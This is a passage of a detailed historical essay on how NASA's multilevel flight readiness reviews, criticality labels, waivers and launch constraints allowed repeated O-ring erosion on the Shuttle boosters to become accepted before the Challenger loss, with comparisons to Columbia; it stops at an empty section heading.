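# Flight readiness reviews and the normalization of deviance before the Challenger and Columbia losses

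## How NASA approved a launch

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable NASA spacecraft that flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. It consisted of an orbiter, which carried the crew, a large external fuel tank and two solid rocket boosters. NASA lost two orbiters and their crews. Challenger broke apart during its launch in January 1986, after hot gas leaked through a seal in one of the boosters. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, because insulating foam from the tank had damaged its wing during launch. Before each accident, NASA had repeatedly approved flights despite earlier damage of the same kind.

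NASA approved each Space Shuttle flight through the flight readiness review (FRR), a series of meetings that moved up through four levels of management. The reviews began at Level IV, the contractors that built the vehicle. Level III was the project offices at NASA's field centers, including the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the booster rockets. Level II was the Shuttle program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Texas, and Level I was the Associate Administrator for Space Flight at headquarters in Washington. In January 1986, Arnold Aldrich held the Level II post and Jesse Moore the Level I post.

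*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reconstructs the launch approval process for mission 51-L, which ended with the loss of Challenger and its crew on 28 January 1986. The Commission found that NASA had followed its procedure on that flight, so the paperwork for 51-L shows how the system normally ran.

### From contractor to headquarters

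Moore started the process on 13 December 1985 with a message that scheduled the Level I review for 15 January and gave dates for the steps before it. Officials at Kennedy Space Center (the launch site in Florida), Johnson and Marshall then issued their own directives for the lower reviews.

Each contractor held an internal review, as its contract required, and certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly. The certificate covered the adequacy of the hardware's design, its performance against requirements, its configuration and its documentation. Joseph Kilminster signed on 9 January for Morton Thiokol, which made the motors of the solid rocket boosters.

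Marshall reviewed the boosters in up to five successive briefings, according to *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report. The appendix names four: a preboard on the motor, a board on the whole booster, a board for Marshall's Shuttle projects office and a Center Board. A presentation to the center's director, William Lucas, came last. Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's project managers presented charts at these sessions. According to a NASA chart in the record of the Commission's hearing of 6 February 1986, a lower-level review covered changes to the lists of hazards and critical parts, hardware that did not conform to specification, unplanned work still open, and the readiness of support teams. For 51-L the last three Marshall boards met on 3, 8 and 13 January.

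The Level II step combined these certificates into one. The manager of each part of the Shuttle endorsed a Certification of Flight Readiness, certifying that manufacture, assembly, test and checkout were complete and that the contractor had vouched for design and performance. Kilminster and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, signed the booster endorsement on 15 January, the day of the Level I review.

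The Level I review was the meeting that people at NASA meant when they spoke of "the" FRR. Moore chaired it. NASA's Chief Engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project managers and senior contractor staff attended. The Commission put it about two weeks before launch in one place and nominally ten days before in another, and a chart that NASA showed the Presidential Commission put it at about one week. For 51-L, which flew after delays, the gap was 13 days. That chart also set out what the review had to cover, in four items:

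- the overall status of the vehicle, and its baseline configuration described through significant changes since the last mission;
- significant problems resolved since the last review, and significant anomalies from the previous flight;
- all open items and constraints still to be resolved before the mission;
- all new waivers since the last flight.

After the review, Moore issued a directive on 23 January declaring 51-L ready to fly once staff had closed the open work, finished the remaining action items and completed a satisfactory countdown. He identified no problem with the boosters in it.

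Two further steps covered issues that arose after the review. One day before the scheduled launch, managers met for the L-1 meeting, where they closed the remaining actions, discussed new or continuing anomalies and heard the weather forecast. The Associate Administrator signed off the closed actions and reaffirmed the commitment to fly. The L-1 meeting for 51-L took place on 25 January, and no technical issue came up. The Mission Management Team, which Moore's office set up for each flight, was responsible from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the orbiter after landing. It advised the program manager on anomalies and on changes to launch rules.

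By this stage the default had changed, and approval stood unless somebody objected. When crosswinds stopped the launch on 27 January, the team polled its participants on trying again the next morning and asked them to name any constraint. At 2 p.m. that day, with temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit forecast, the team went ahead with the countdown and fueling and asked members to call if a problem arose.

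### Labels, waivers and constraints

The Level I managers at the top of the review process could not inspect a Shuttle themselves, so they relied on labels and records to learn which parts mattered and which problems were still open.

According to the Presidential Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*, engineers gave each component a criticality rating based on the worst that could follow if it failed. Criticality 1 meant the loss of life or vehicle, Criticality 2 meant the loss of the mission, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An R after the number meant that the part had a backup, so a Criticality 1R item would destroy the vehicle only if both the part and its backup failed.

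In 1977, NASA headquarters adopted a rule, quoted in the Presidential Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, that every flight subsystem had to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the mission could still end successfully after one failure in the subsystem. The rule exempted the primary structure, the pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, the heat shield that failed on Columbia in 2003. Any other part that didn't meet the rule became a Criticality 1 item, and NASA could fly it only under a waiver, a signed decision to fly despite an unmet requirement.

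NASA kept the Criticality 1 components on a Critical Items List. Each entry described how the part could fail, the causes and effect of the failure, and the "rationale for retention", the argument for keeping the part in the design despite the risk. For the field joint, the seam between two segments of the booster motor, the stated effect was the loss of mission, vehicle and crew. The rationale was based on tests and on the good record of the Titan III rocket, which had a similar joint. Level I approved the waiver for the field joint in March 1983.

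That is acceptable, because every rocket has some parts that cannot have a backup, and listing them with reasons is better than leaving them unlisted. But the label was useful only if it reached the people who handled the part, and often it did not. The Commission found that technicians' work instructions at Kennedy gave no criticality levels. Marshall's problem reports continued to list the field joint as 1R for years after it was reclassified as Criticality 1, and a tracking system there still listed it as 1R more than five weeks after the accident.

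NASA labeled parts by criticality and managed problems through anomaly reports, tracking systems and launch constraints. An in-flight anomaly was an unexpected event or an unexplained departure from past experience during a mission. From the second Shuttle flight on, the program manager required project offices to present each official anomaly to a Level II board and to close it with a signed form. Marshall also ran a Problem Assessment System, which gave each problem a record number and tracked it until it was closed.

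A launch constraint was the strongest flag, marking an unresolved problem serious enough to justify a decision not to launch. Marshall wrote in a 1980 letter that open problems in Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R "will be considered launch constraints until resolved", or until "sufficient rationale, i.e., different configuration, etc., exists" to conclude that the problem would not occur on the vehicle about to fly.

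To use the second route, a manager had to show that the problem *would not occur*, for instance because the next vehicle used a different part. Mulloy described a looser standard to the Commission. Asked what a constraint meant, he said that "we have to address the observations" at the flight readiness review. The chairman, William Rogers, asked whether that meant thinking about them. Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis that had found such damage acceptable still held.

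The 1980 wording required the rationale to rule out a repeat of the problem, so a repeat counted against the launch, but on Mulloy's account it could count in the launch's favor if it was no worse than earlier occurrences. Mulloy could apply his version flight after flight without anyone fixing the hardware, and he did so with the booster seals from July 1985.

Managers at the Level I review could also postpone a fix by assigning it as an action marked "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", which meant that nobody had to complete it before the next flight.

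### Where the design could fail

After the accident, a NASA team reviewed the 51-L certification papers, and the Commission printed the team's findings as the *NASA Pre-Launch Activities Team Report*. The team judged the review structure sound and blamed inadequate engineering knowledge behind the launch decision. NASA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the team's own account of the process makes it hard to accept in full.

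The reviews dealt mainly with changes. In what the team called the "delta" approach, managers took an engineering baseline as given and looked at what had changed since. If the baseline was wrong, the procedure would not necessarily reveal the error. A recurring anomaly also tended to lose significance each time somebody reported it. The four items on NASA's chart follow the same pattern and include changes since the last mission, anomalies from the previous flight and *new* waivers. A waiver appeared on the Level I agenda only once, and two years later it was part of the baseline, where a reviewer new to the job might never hear of it.

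Each level also saw a summary prepared by the level below. In February 1985 Thiokol and Marshall reviewed damage from the previous month's flight. The Commission's appendix reproduces 26 charts from the presentation to the booster board and 18 from the presentation to the projects board four days later. At the Level I review Mulloy showed two. A headquarters review covering an entire Shuttle has to condense, and the cuts do not imply that anyone meant to hide anything. But Mulloy, who chose the two charts, managed the hardware in question, and Moore had no routine way of knowing what the other charts contained.

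Until 1983 the Level III offices also had to report all their problems and trends to Level II, except those on hardware that was not flight-critical. In March of that year Level II limited this requirement to problems with shared hardware and physical interfaces. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, had submitted the change. He said in 1986 that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive for the Shuttle's operational phase. Marshall still compiled a monthly list of open problems, but throughout 1984 and 1985 the only copy sent to Johnson went to an engineer in the flight control division, not to the program manager's office.

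After the cut, project offices still had to tell Level II about launch constraints. Marshall did not report the one it had placed on the booster seals, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about it when they reviewed 51-L.

Reviewers also had too little time between flights. Technicians needed weeks to recover, ship and dismantle a pair of boosters, and by 1985 the boards for the next mission often met before they had finished. The booster board for mission 51-B met on 8 April 1985, four days before the preceding mission launched. Mission 61-C launched on 12 January 1986, and the Marshall boards for 51-L had finished by the 13th, before anyone could inspect 61-C's boosters. The lag also affected other hardware. The Challenger crew took off without knowing that a wheel brake on 61-C had failed seriously, though their flight was due to make the first landing at Kennedy since a similar brake problem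 had stopped landings there the previous April. The Commission concluded that if NASA could not deal with such problems before the next flight, either the program was moving too fast or its safety organization needed strengthening.

NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance organization was meant to catch what project managers missed. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned it. No one had said what the reliability engineers thought of a launch or whether the quality staff were satisfied. The Mission Management Team for 51-L, Challenger's final flight, had no safety representative.

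On paper, the Chief Engineer, who attended the Level I review, was responsible for safety, reliability and quality assurance across NASA. Of his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of his time on this work for the Shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the quality director reported to the head of Science and Engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware the quality staff were supposed to check. Kennedy's safety offices answered to the supervisors in charge of preparing the vehicles. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers but lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware.

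NASA had deliberately let much of its safety oversight shrink. Managers declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after its test flights, and the Rogers Commission inferred that they then expected routine flights to need less safety work. Marshall's safety staff fell while the flight rate rose. A Crew Safety Panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had stopped working by 1981. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967, continued its work, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint in detail.

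The Commission thought that a stronger safety office could have stopped the launch. Its best evidence is that nobody at Marshall had plotted the trend in seal damage, although the data were on file. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, said that once someone assembled them properly "the data just jumps off the page at you", but he was speaking after the accident, when everyone knew which data to assemble. A larger safety staff would have been more likely to plot the trend, but NASA's handling of Columbia in 2003 gives some reason to doubt that managers would have acted on it.

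### The process in 2003

NASA kept the basic structure of its multilevel launch reviews after Challenger. Jeff Howell, the director of Johnson Space Center, described it to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in March 2003, and his testimony appears in the Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003). The Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I board, which met about two weeks before each mission. Howell was a voting member and signed the certificate for flight. The manual *Requirements and Procedures for Certification of Flight Readiness* set out the certification steps, and the investigators reprinted it as an appendix to their report.

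By 1989, safety staff had a formal place in the flight readiness review. For STS-29, which flew that year, the safety division at headquarters wrote a *Mission Safety Evaluation* for the review and updated it for a further review two days before launch. The division had to record significant risk factors that were unresolved, or that changed or might change the risk the program had already accepted. Howell told the Board in 2003 that every contractor and every directorate at Johnson had its own safety people, and that he kept a separate safety organization in addition to these.

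The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *The Accidentʼs Organizational Causes* (2003) that it had expected to see the safety organization deeply engaged at every level of Shuttle management, including the flight readiness review and the Mission Management Team, but that this was not the case. NASA had filled many of the safety roles that were empty in 1986, but the people in them did not press the question of debris hitting the heat shield.

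How the program handled a problem still depended on its label. The program had to analyze and report on anything classed as an in-flight anomaly, so a decision to withhold that label, as happened with a loss of foam from the external tank in 2002, determined how closely the next review would examine the problem. Engineers and managers also called a problem "in-family" if the program had met it before, analyzed it and understood it, and "out-of-family" if it was new or outside the expected range. "In-family" is close to Mulloy's "within our experience base", but it requires that somebody understand the problem. Previous experience is the easiest of these conditions to demonstrate at a review, since it takes only a list of earlier flights.

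## How O-ring damage was given an allowable limit

Morton Thiokol designed the booster joints on the assumption that hot gas would not burn their rubber seals. By September 1984 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, was telling flight readiness reviews that some burning was "allowable". The change took seven years, and engineers supported most of the steps with tests and calculations.

The booster motor was a steel tube about 12 feet across that workers at Kennedy assembled from segments. At each field joint, a rim on the upper segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two O-rings, each 0.280 inch thick, ran around the clevis, and putty filled the space between them and the burning propellant. The designers expected ignition to drive the putty outward and compress the air ahead of it, which would push the primary ring into the gap it had to close.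 The secondary ring behind it was the backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between the motor and its nozzle.

### The joint that opened

In September 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. The case passed, but instruments between the two O-rings showed that the tang and the inner wall of the clevis bent apart under pressure. Thiokol had expected the pressure to push them together. A Thiokol supervisor told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they separated by as much as 0.052 inch. The case walls were thinner than the joint, so they bulged under pressure and levered it open. NASA called this joint rotation.

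Thiokol denied that the test had exposed a flaw. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Marshall's official history, the engineers had put the same rings through 20 cycles of pressure and release, and the rings leaked only in the last few. Thiokol concluded that repeated squeezing had cut the rubber, and that a joint able to survive so many cycles was sound. This was a reasonable explanation for the leaks, but it did not explain the gap.

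Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term fix was a new tang. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Q. Miller, signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The second followed further pressure tests and made three objections:

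- The opening joint forced the primary ring to seal by squeezing out into the gap, contrary to industry and government practice for O-rings.
- The secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely.
- Thiokol's contract required seals that engineers could verify, and tests had shown the secondary to be unsatisfactory.

The Commission found no reply to Miller. Ray also took his data to two O-ring manufacturers, and one told him the gap was larger than any in its experience.

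Ray and Miller lost the argument mainly because the motors kept working. Thiokol fired seven full-scale motors on the ground before the first Shuttle flight, and none leaked. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall's managers gave these firings far more weight than the bad readings from the pressure tests. They also deferred to Thiokol, because Marshall's own specialists worked on liquid-fuel engines. Ray's group asked for a new joint on later hardware but never recommended grounding the boosters, and after repeated refusals it settled for tight assembly rules.

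The test firings were weaker evidence than they looked because the test seals had extra protection. After assembling a test motor, engineers crawled through the hollow center of the propellant and packed more putty into any voids, which they did not do for flight motors.

By 1982 further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, so they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. But most of them still expected the secondary ring to work. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's Shuttle office, told the Commission that the joint lost its redundancy only if the parts fitted together unusually badly and the primary ring failed after roughly the first 170 milliseconds. This belief shaped how managers judged the O-ring damage that soon appeared on flights.

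### The 41-C rationale

Technicians found the first burned O-ring after STS-2, the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before Challenger's last flight. Marshall told headquarters about the anomaly but did not raise it in the reviews for STS-3. Its engineers blamed a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil, which they thought had formed because humid air made the putty tacky, and they planned to refrigerate the putty. This explanation put the fault in the assembly, so engineers could still expect no O-ring damage. After STS-6, in April 1983, inspectors found heat marks on primary rings in both nozzle joints, and the next reviews did not discuss those either.

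O-ring damage became an issue in the flight readiness reviews after mission 41-B in February 1984, when gas eroded one field-joint O-ring and one nozzle O-ring. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall had to justify flying the same joints again on 41-C in April.

Thiokol reasoned that hot gas came through a hole in the putty as a narrow jet and struck an O-ring that had already sealed. Because the jet would last only until gas had filled the small space between the putty and the ring, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times the pressure in the motor. Thiokol therefore concluded that a ring with the worst possible erosion would still seal. At the end of March 1984, the Level I review accepted this argument and approved 41-C, "accepting the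 possibility of some O-ring erosion".

*The Challenger Accident* describes this as weakening the standard from no erosion to "acceptable erosion" with a numerical margin. *Casing Joint Design* (1986), a chapter by a House committee that investigated the disaster, argues that the joint was no longer working as designed once gas had breached the putty, so an "allowable degree of erosion" meant "an allowable percentage of failure".

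Several engineers had doubts. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring, and that its plans for solving the problem were "very weak". George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, had experience with the Titan rocket, whose segments fitted together so closely that some of its O-rings were never exposed to pressure. Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. Morefield wrote to Mulloy that he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail, and asked for a panel to study the putty. None of these engineers asked NASA to stop flying, and Mulloy later said that nobody ever had.

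The margin in the 41-C argument was 0.005 inch, or about 5.5 percent. Engineers' figures for damage they had already seen differed by more than that. For the field-joint ring on 41-B, the Presidential Commission's appendix gives a depth of 0.040 inch, Marshall's problem report gives up to 0.050, and Coates wrote of 0.065.

Mulloy gave a much larger margin in May 1986, when Robert Hotz, a Commission member, asked him to quantify it. He said that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, and that the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inch, "a factor of two and a half". Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the reviews had relied on 0.090 inch against 0.095 inch, and Mulloy agreed.

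Mulloy calculated his figure with a later and higher sealing limit than the reviews had used, and he attributed that limit to hot-gas tests. The Commission found a test at 0.125 inch in the rationale for a lighter motor case that first flew in April 1983, a year before the 41-C review. Mulloy also replaced the worst predicted erosion with the worst observed. This accounted for more of the increase, since dividing 0.125 by the predicted 0.090 gives a factor of only 1.4. The prediction was meant as a ceiling on any flight, whereas 0.053 was the deepest erosion found on the motors recovered by then.

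The table, compiled from the Commission's appendix, lists every flight, before Challenger's last, on which gas measurably eroded an O-ring in these joints. Each depth is the greatest on any primary ring on that flight, in inches.

| Flight | Field joints | Nozzle joints | Soot past a primary ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 | none | no |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | no |
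| 41-C, April 1984 | none | 0.034 | no |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | nozzle |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 | none | field and nozzle |
| 51-D, April 1985 | none | 0.068 | no |
| 51-B, April 1985 | none | 0.171 | nozzle |
| 51-G, June 1985 | none | 0.023 | nozzle |
| 51-I, August 1985 | none | 0.064 | no |
| 61-A, October 1985 | none | 0.075 | field |
| 61-B, November 1985 | none | 0.039 | nozzle |
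| 61-C, January 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | nozzle |

### A leak test that made holes

The holes in the putty came partly from NASA's test of the seals. After joining two segments, technicians pumped gas into the space between the O-rings to see whether they would hold it. The gas pushed the secondary ring outward, where it needed to be at ignition, but pushed the primary inward, to the wrong side of its groove. When the motor lit, the primary ring had to cross the groove before it could seal.

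The leak test could also pass a bad ring, because the putty behind the primary ring might hold the pressure by itself. Technicians first tested at 50 psi. In 1982 the original putty's manufacturer discontinued it, and the replacement, which first flew in August 1983, could withstand 50 psi without help from the ring. Thiokol and Marshall therefore raised the test pressure to 100 psi and then 200 psi, enough to blow through the putty, so that only a working ring could hold the pressure. They tested field joints at 200 psi starting with flight 41-B and nozzle joints at 200 psi starting with 51-D, except that the next flight, 51-B, still had its nozzle joints tested at 100 psi. The higher pressure left gaps in the putty, normally about an inch wide, and at ignition each gap could direct a jet of hot gas at the primary ring.

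The Presidential Commission reported an anomaly in a nozzle joint on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. Its own list of flights gives one in eight, five in eight and seven in eight, which puts the middle figure nearer 63 percent. The Commission also wrote that over half the missions after the change to 200 psi had erosion or soot in the field joints, compared with one of the first nine flights. Its list shows six of 15 after the change, even counting heat marks.

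The evidence is consistent with the test doing harm, but it does not isolate the test as the cause. The new putty and a motor with higher internal pressure both came into use in the summer of 1983, shortly before the test pressure rose. The nozzle flights tested at 100 and 200 psi all had the new putty and the stronger motor, and the difference between the two groups is two flights.

Engineers suspected long before the accident that the leak test could contribute to O-ring erosion. Miller warned in February 1984 that the test might be displacing the putty, and in April Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded that the test's higher pressure might increase erosion. Mulloy answered "Yes, sir" when Commission member Arthur Walker asked whether it had concerned him that the leak check could cause his primary problem.

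Thiokol still recommended the higher test pressure, and NASA accepted it. A ring that could not seal might destroy the vehicle, while erosion up to 0.090 inch was acceptable under the 41-C rationale. The decision was therefore defensible, but only if that limit was sound.

### Gas past the primary ring

Mission 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch up to that time. Hot gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints. In one joint, the gas blackened the grease behind the primary ring over 110 degrees of the circumference and heated 29.5 inches of the secondary ring. No secondary ring had shown the effect of heat before.

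The deepest O-ring erosion on 51-C was 0.038 inch, less than on STS-2. But the 0.090-inch ceiling applied to a jet of gas striking a ring that had already sealed, and on 51-C gas had flowed around rings that had not yet sealed. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, told the Commission that this kind of flow removed rubber "much, much faster". He called it a race between the ring's erosion and its movement into place.

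Mulloy saw that the old argument might not cover this case and urgently requested the "limiting mechanism for flow past the primary". Thiokol replied on 8 February with the maximum expected erosion for both rings. It acknowledged that the gas seal could be lost and recorded the resolution as "accept risk". Its engineers also interpreted the heating of the secondary ring as a sign that the joint had a working backup, although NASA had classified it two years earlier as having none. They concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable".

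In June, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, which had flown that April, and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, about three-fifths of its thickness. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch, the first erosion of a secondary ring in flight. By then Thiokol had lowered its predicted maximum from 0.090 inch to 0.070. The primary ring's erosion was 2.4 times the revised figure and also exceeded the 0.125 inch that Mulloy later cited as the limit for sealing.

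Mulloy told the Commission that the model assumed a sealed primary ring. With the primary open, gas had a second space to fill, so it flowed for longer and burned more rubber. He blamed the 100 psi leak test, in which putty could have hidden a ring that was unable to seal. His remedy was to test every later nozzle joint at 200 psi. He placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, but not on the field joint.

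In questioning Mulloy, Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the Commission, said NASA had based its decisions about both joints on calculations of maximum erosion, and the nozzle had just shown that its calculation "wasn't any good". She said the field joint's calculation should at least have been suspect. Mulloy replied that the 51-B ring had never been capable of sealing, and that the weaker pressure test had missed this. The 200 psi test always blew through the putty, he said, so any ring that passed it must be able to seal. Field joints had been getting that test since 41-B, so he considered them already protected.

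His answer addressed the risk that putty could hide a faulty ring, but it did not justify the erosion limit. On 51-C, both damaged field joints had passed a 200 psi test, and gas still got past their primary rings. The test could not have ruled this out, because it pushed the primary ring in the opposite direction from the motor. A ring that held gas during assembly could still move too slowly at ignition.

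Differences between the joints also made the field joint more worrying than the nozzle joint. Boisjoly's account on the Online Ethics Center website describes the nozzle joint's secondary ring as a face seal, unlike the one in the field joint. The nozzle joint was also stiffer, and its secondary ring had held on 51-B. In a field joint, rotation could lift the secondary ring off the metal. Irving Davids, who managed the booster program at headquarters, reported in July 1985 that some people considered field-joint erosion more critical for this reason. Russell estimated in August that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Its chances of sealing fell from 170 to 330 milliseconds and were slight from 330 to 600.

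In *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, a memo of 31 July to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Boisjoly (1985) wrote that the same sequence could occur in a field joint, and that it would then be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Ride pressed Mulloy on the same point a year later.

Managers had one good reason to treat the field joint as safer than the nozzle joint, since it suffered much less damage. Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters on 19 August 1985 that gas had eroded 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They still named the field joint as their highest concern because its backup was worse. They proposed thicker O-rings in the short term and a redesigned tang within 27 months, and Marshall had already ordered 72 steel segments with the new tang. They concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime, provided that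 every joint passed the 200 psi test and met two assembly conditions.

After 51-B, the worst erosion seen in flight became a standard for judging later damage. Thiokol argued in August that erosion could be no worse than it had been on that flight. In October, a nozzle O-ring on 61-A eroded by 0.075 inch, more than the 0.070-inch maximum Thiokol had predicted before the 51-B result. In his next briefing to Level I, Mulloy described the damage as "within previously accepted experience". Thiokol had by then extended its model to the nozzle joints, so the prediction may also have changed.

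Two years after the accident, Mulloy reconsidered and said that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgment, it was accepting the condition of the 51-B joint as something to fly with.

### Feynman on the safety factor

The physicist Richard Feynman objected to the idea of the margin itself in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had pointed out that the erosion on 51-C went only a third of the way to the center of the ring, and that in an experiment a ring had failed only when it was cut all the way to the center. They called this "a safety factor of three".

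Engineers use a safety factor to cover loads and flaws they cannot foresee. Feynman gave the example of a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a factor of three, because the design allowed for no cracks. The O-rings were likewise not designed to erode. Feynman called erosion "a clue that something was wrong" and said nobody could infer safety from it.

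Feynman also attacked the mathematical model of erosion. It was based on the assumption that the rubber lost depended only on heat, raised to a power of 0.58 chosen to fit data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve, and others were half. Feynman concluded that, from this cause alone, a flight might reasonably produce twice the predicted erosion. Twice 0.090 inch is 0.180 inch, more than any ring had survived in the tests that managers cited. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain because it depended on unpredictable holes in the putty.

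Mulloy answered that erosion meant the joint was working, because a ring that eroded had still sealed. He called it "an O-ring erosion problem not a joint leak problem". This was reasonable for STS-2 and 41-B, where no gas got past the damaged rings, but it was much harder to maintain after 51-C. On 51-B, the nozzle ring had not sealed at all.

Engineers sometimes allow known damage in a working part, and Feynman did not rule this out. NASA accepted cracks in the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines on the grounds that they grew slowly and inspectors could find them between flights. "This may in fact be true," Feynman wrote, though he doubted that anyone knew it well enough. He noted that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering rules that would give credit for slow crack growth, but only after careful analysis with known models and thoroughly tested materials. The O-rings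 met neither condition, and an O-ring eroded within a fraction of a second of ignition, so nobody could inspect and replace it partway through.

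## How the O-ring problem dropped out of the approval record

When NASA reviewed Challenger for its last flight in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall were still looking for a way to stop the O-rings burning, but the review papers did not mention O-rings. Managers had taken the problem off the agenda through three kinds of decision. They accepted a risk when they judged the damage tolerable and flew. They waived a rule when they signed permission to fly with hardware that did not meet it. They closed a record when they declared that a problem needed no more tracking, which was supposed to happen only after somebody had fixed the hardware and checked the fix. Over three years, managers began to treat these decisions as substitutes for one another.

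### The 1983 waiver

Marshall first listed the booster joint in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, although the engineers who wrote the entry acknowledged that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed at higher pressures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked the program manager, Arnold Aldrich, about this wording in 1986, and he said he would classify the joint as Criticality 1.

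The joint was classified as 1R for the first five missions, and Marshall changed it to 1 on 17 December 1982. On 1 December, Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, had written the argument for keeping the joint. He had to justify flying on a single seal, but part of his evidence was a test showing that the joint would not open far enough to unseat the secondary ring, which implied that the joint had two seals. He later said that he "was hoping for 1R" and had thought the test data would be enough to get it.

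A Criticality 1 joint broke NASA's fail-safe rule, so STS-6 needed a waiver. According to the Presidential Commission's appendix on the reviews, Lawrence Mulloy told the Level I review on 17 March 1983 that the criticality change was not an open item. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, did not sign the waiver until 28 March, a week before STS-6 launched. Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had worked on the waiver at Johnson, said that NASA approved it so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

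Weeks said he had relied on a committee that reviewed the Shuttle's propulsion in 1980, and that people in the program thought the booster was "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". The 1980 review was a poor basis for his signature, because it predated the tests that led NASA to remove the R, for redundancy, from the joint's criticality rating. The review panel had also called the evidence on the joint inadequate and asked for more full-scale tests, including a burst test with one O-ring removed. NASA replied that its completed and planned tests were enough, and the committee then approved the motor.

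Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle program at Johnson in 1983, told the Commission that he had approved the waiver because he assumed the backup O-ring would usually work, as did Judson Lovingood at Marshall. The chairman, William Rogers, said this sounded "almost contradictory". Lunney explained that NASA had removed the R, for redundancy, from the joint's criticality rating because the backup might fail in some cases.

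Lunney's position was coherent because a criticality label is supposed to describe the worst case. But neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver mentioned his assumption. On paper, NASA had agreed to rely on one seal, even though managers who approved the waiver believed that they would usually have two. Milton Silveira, NASA's Chief Engineer, said after the accident that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on starting a design change immediately.

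### From 18 pages to one entry

On 31 January 1985, Mulloy sent his urgent request about the damage on 51-C to Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor at Marshall. Mulloy also asked that the review for the next mission, 51-E, cover every case of O-ring erosion and of gas getting past a primary ring.

On 12 February, he and Thiokol took an 18-page analysis to Marshall's projects office. Thiokol concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by", that 51-C had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and that 51-E could show the same behavior, but it still called the condition acceptable.

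At Marshall's Center Board two days later, Mulloy did not discuss the damage in detail. For his Level I briefing on 21 February, the Commission's main report describes a single chart and its appendix reproduces two, but the case for flying was essentially one entry in a problem summary. Gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints, and Mulloy called this an acceptable risk "because of limited exposure and redundancy", with a reference to the 41-C review. The Commission found no mention of temperature.

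Reviewers could not learn from the entry that NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup ring, or that the 41-C argument did not cover gas flowing past a ring that had not yet sealed.

At the Presidential Commission's hearing of 2 May 1986, Mulloy gave a practical reason for the cut. Level I reviews generally lasted four hours, "not two days", he said, and anyone who wanted the full briefing could have it outside the review. But a reviewer would have had to suspect that something important was missing before asking for it.

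Mulloy had also judged that the temperature finding changed little. Thiokol had found that 51-C fitted its earlier experience, and the erosion was no worse than on warm flights. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, pointed out that Thiokol's warning was about blow-by, which was worse on 51-C than on any other flight. Mulloy replied, correctly, that Thiokol had still called the condition acceptable.

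Mission 51-E never flew because of problems with its payload. The Level I reviews for the next two launches did not revisit the damage on 51-C, so headquarters had no second opportunity that spring to learn of the cold-weather warning.

### The constraint that Mulloy set and lifted

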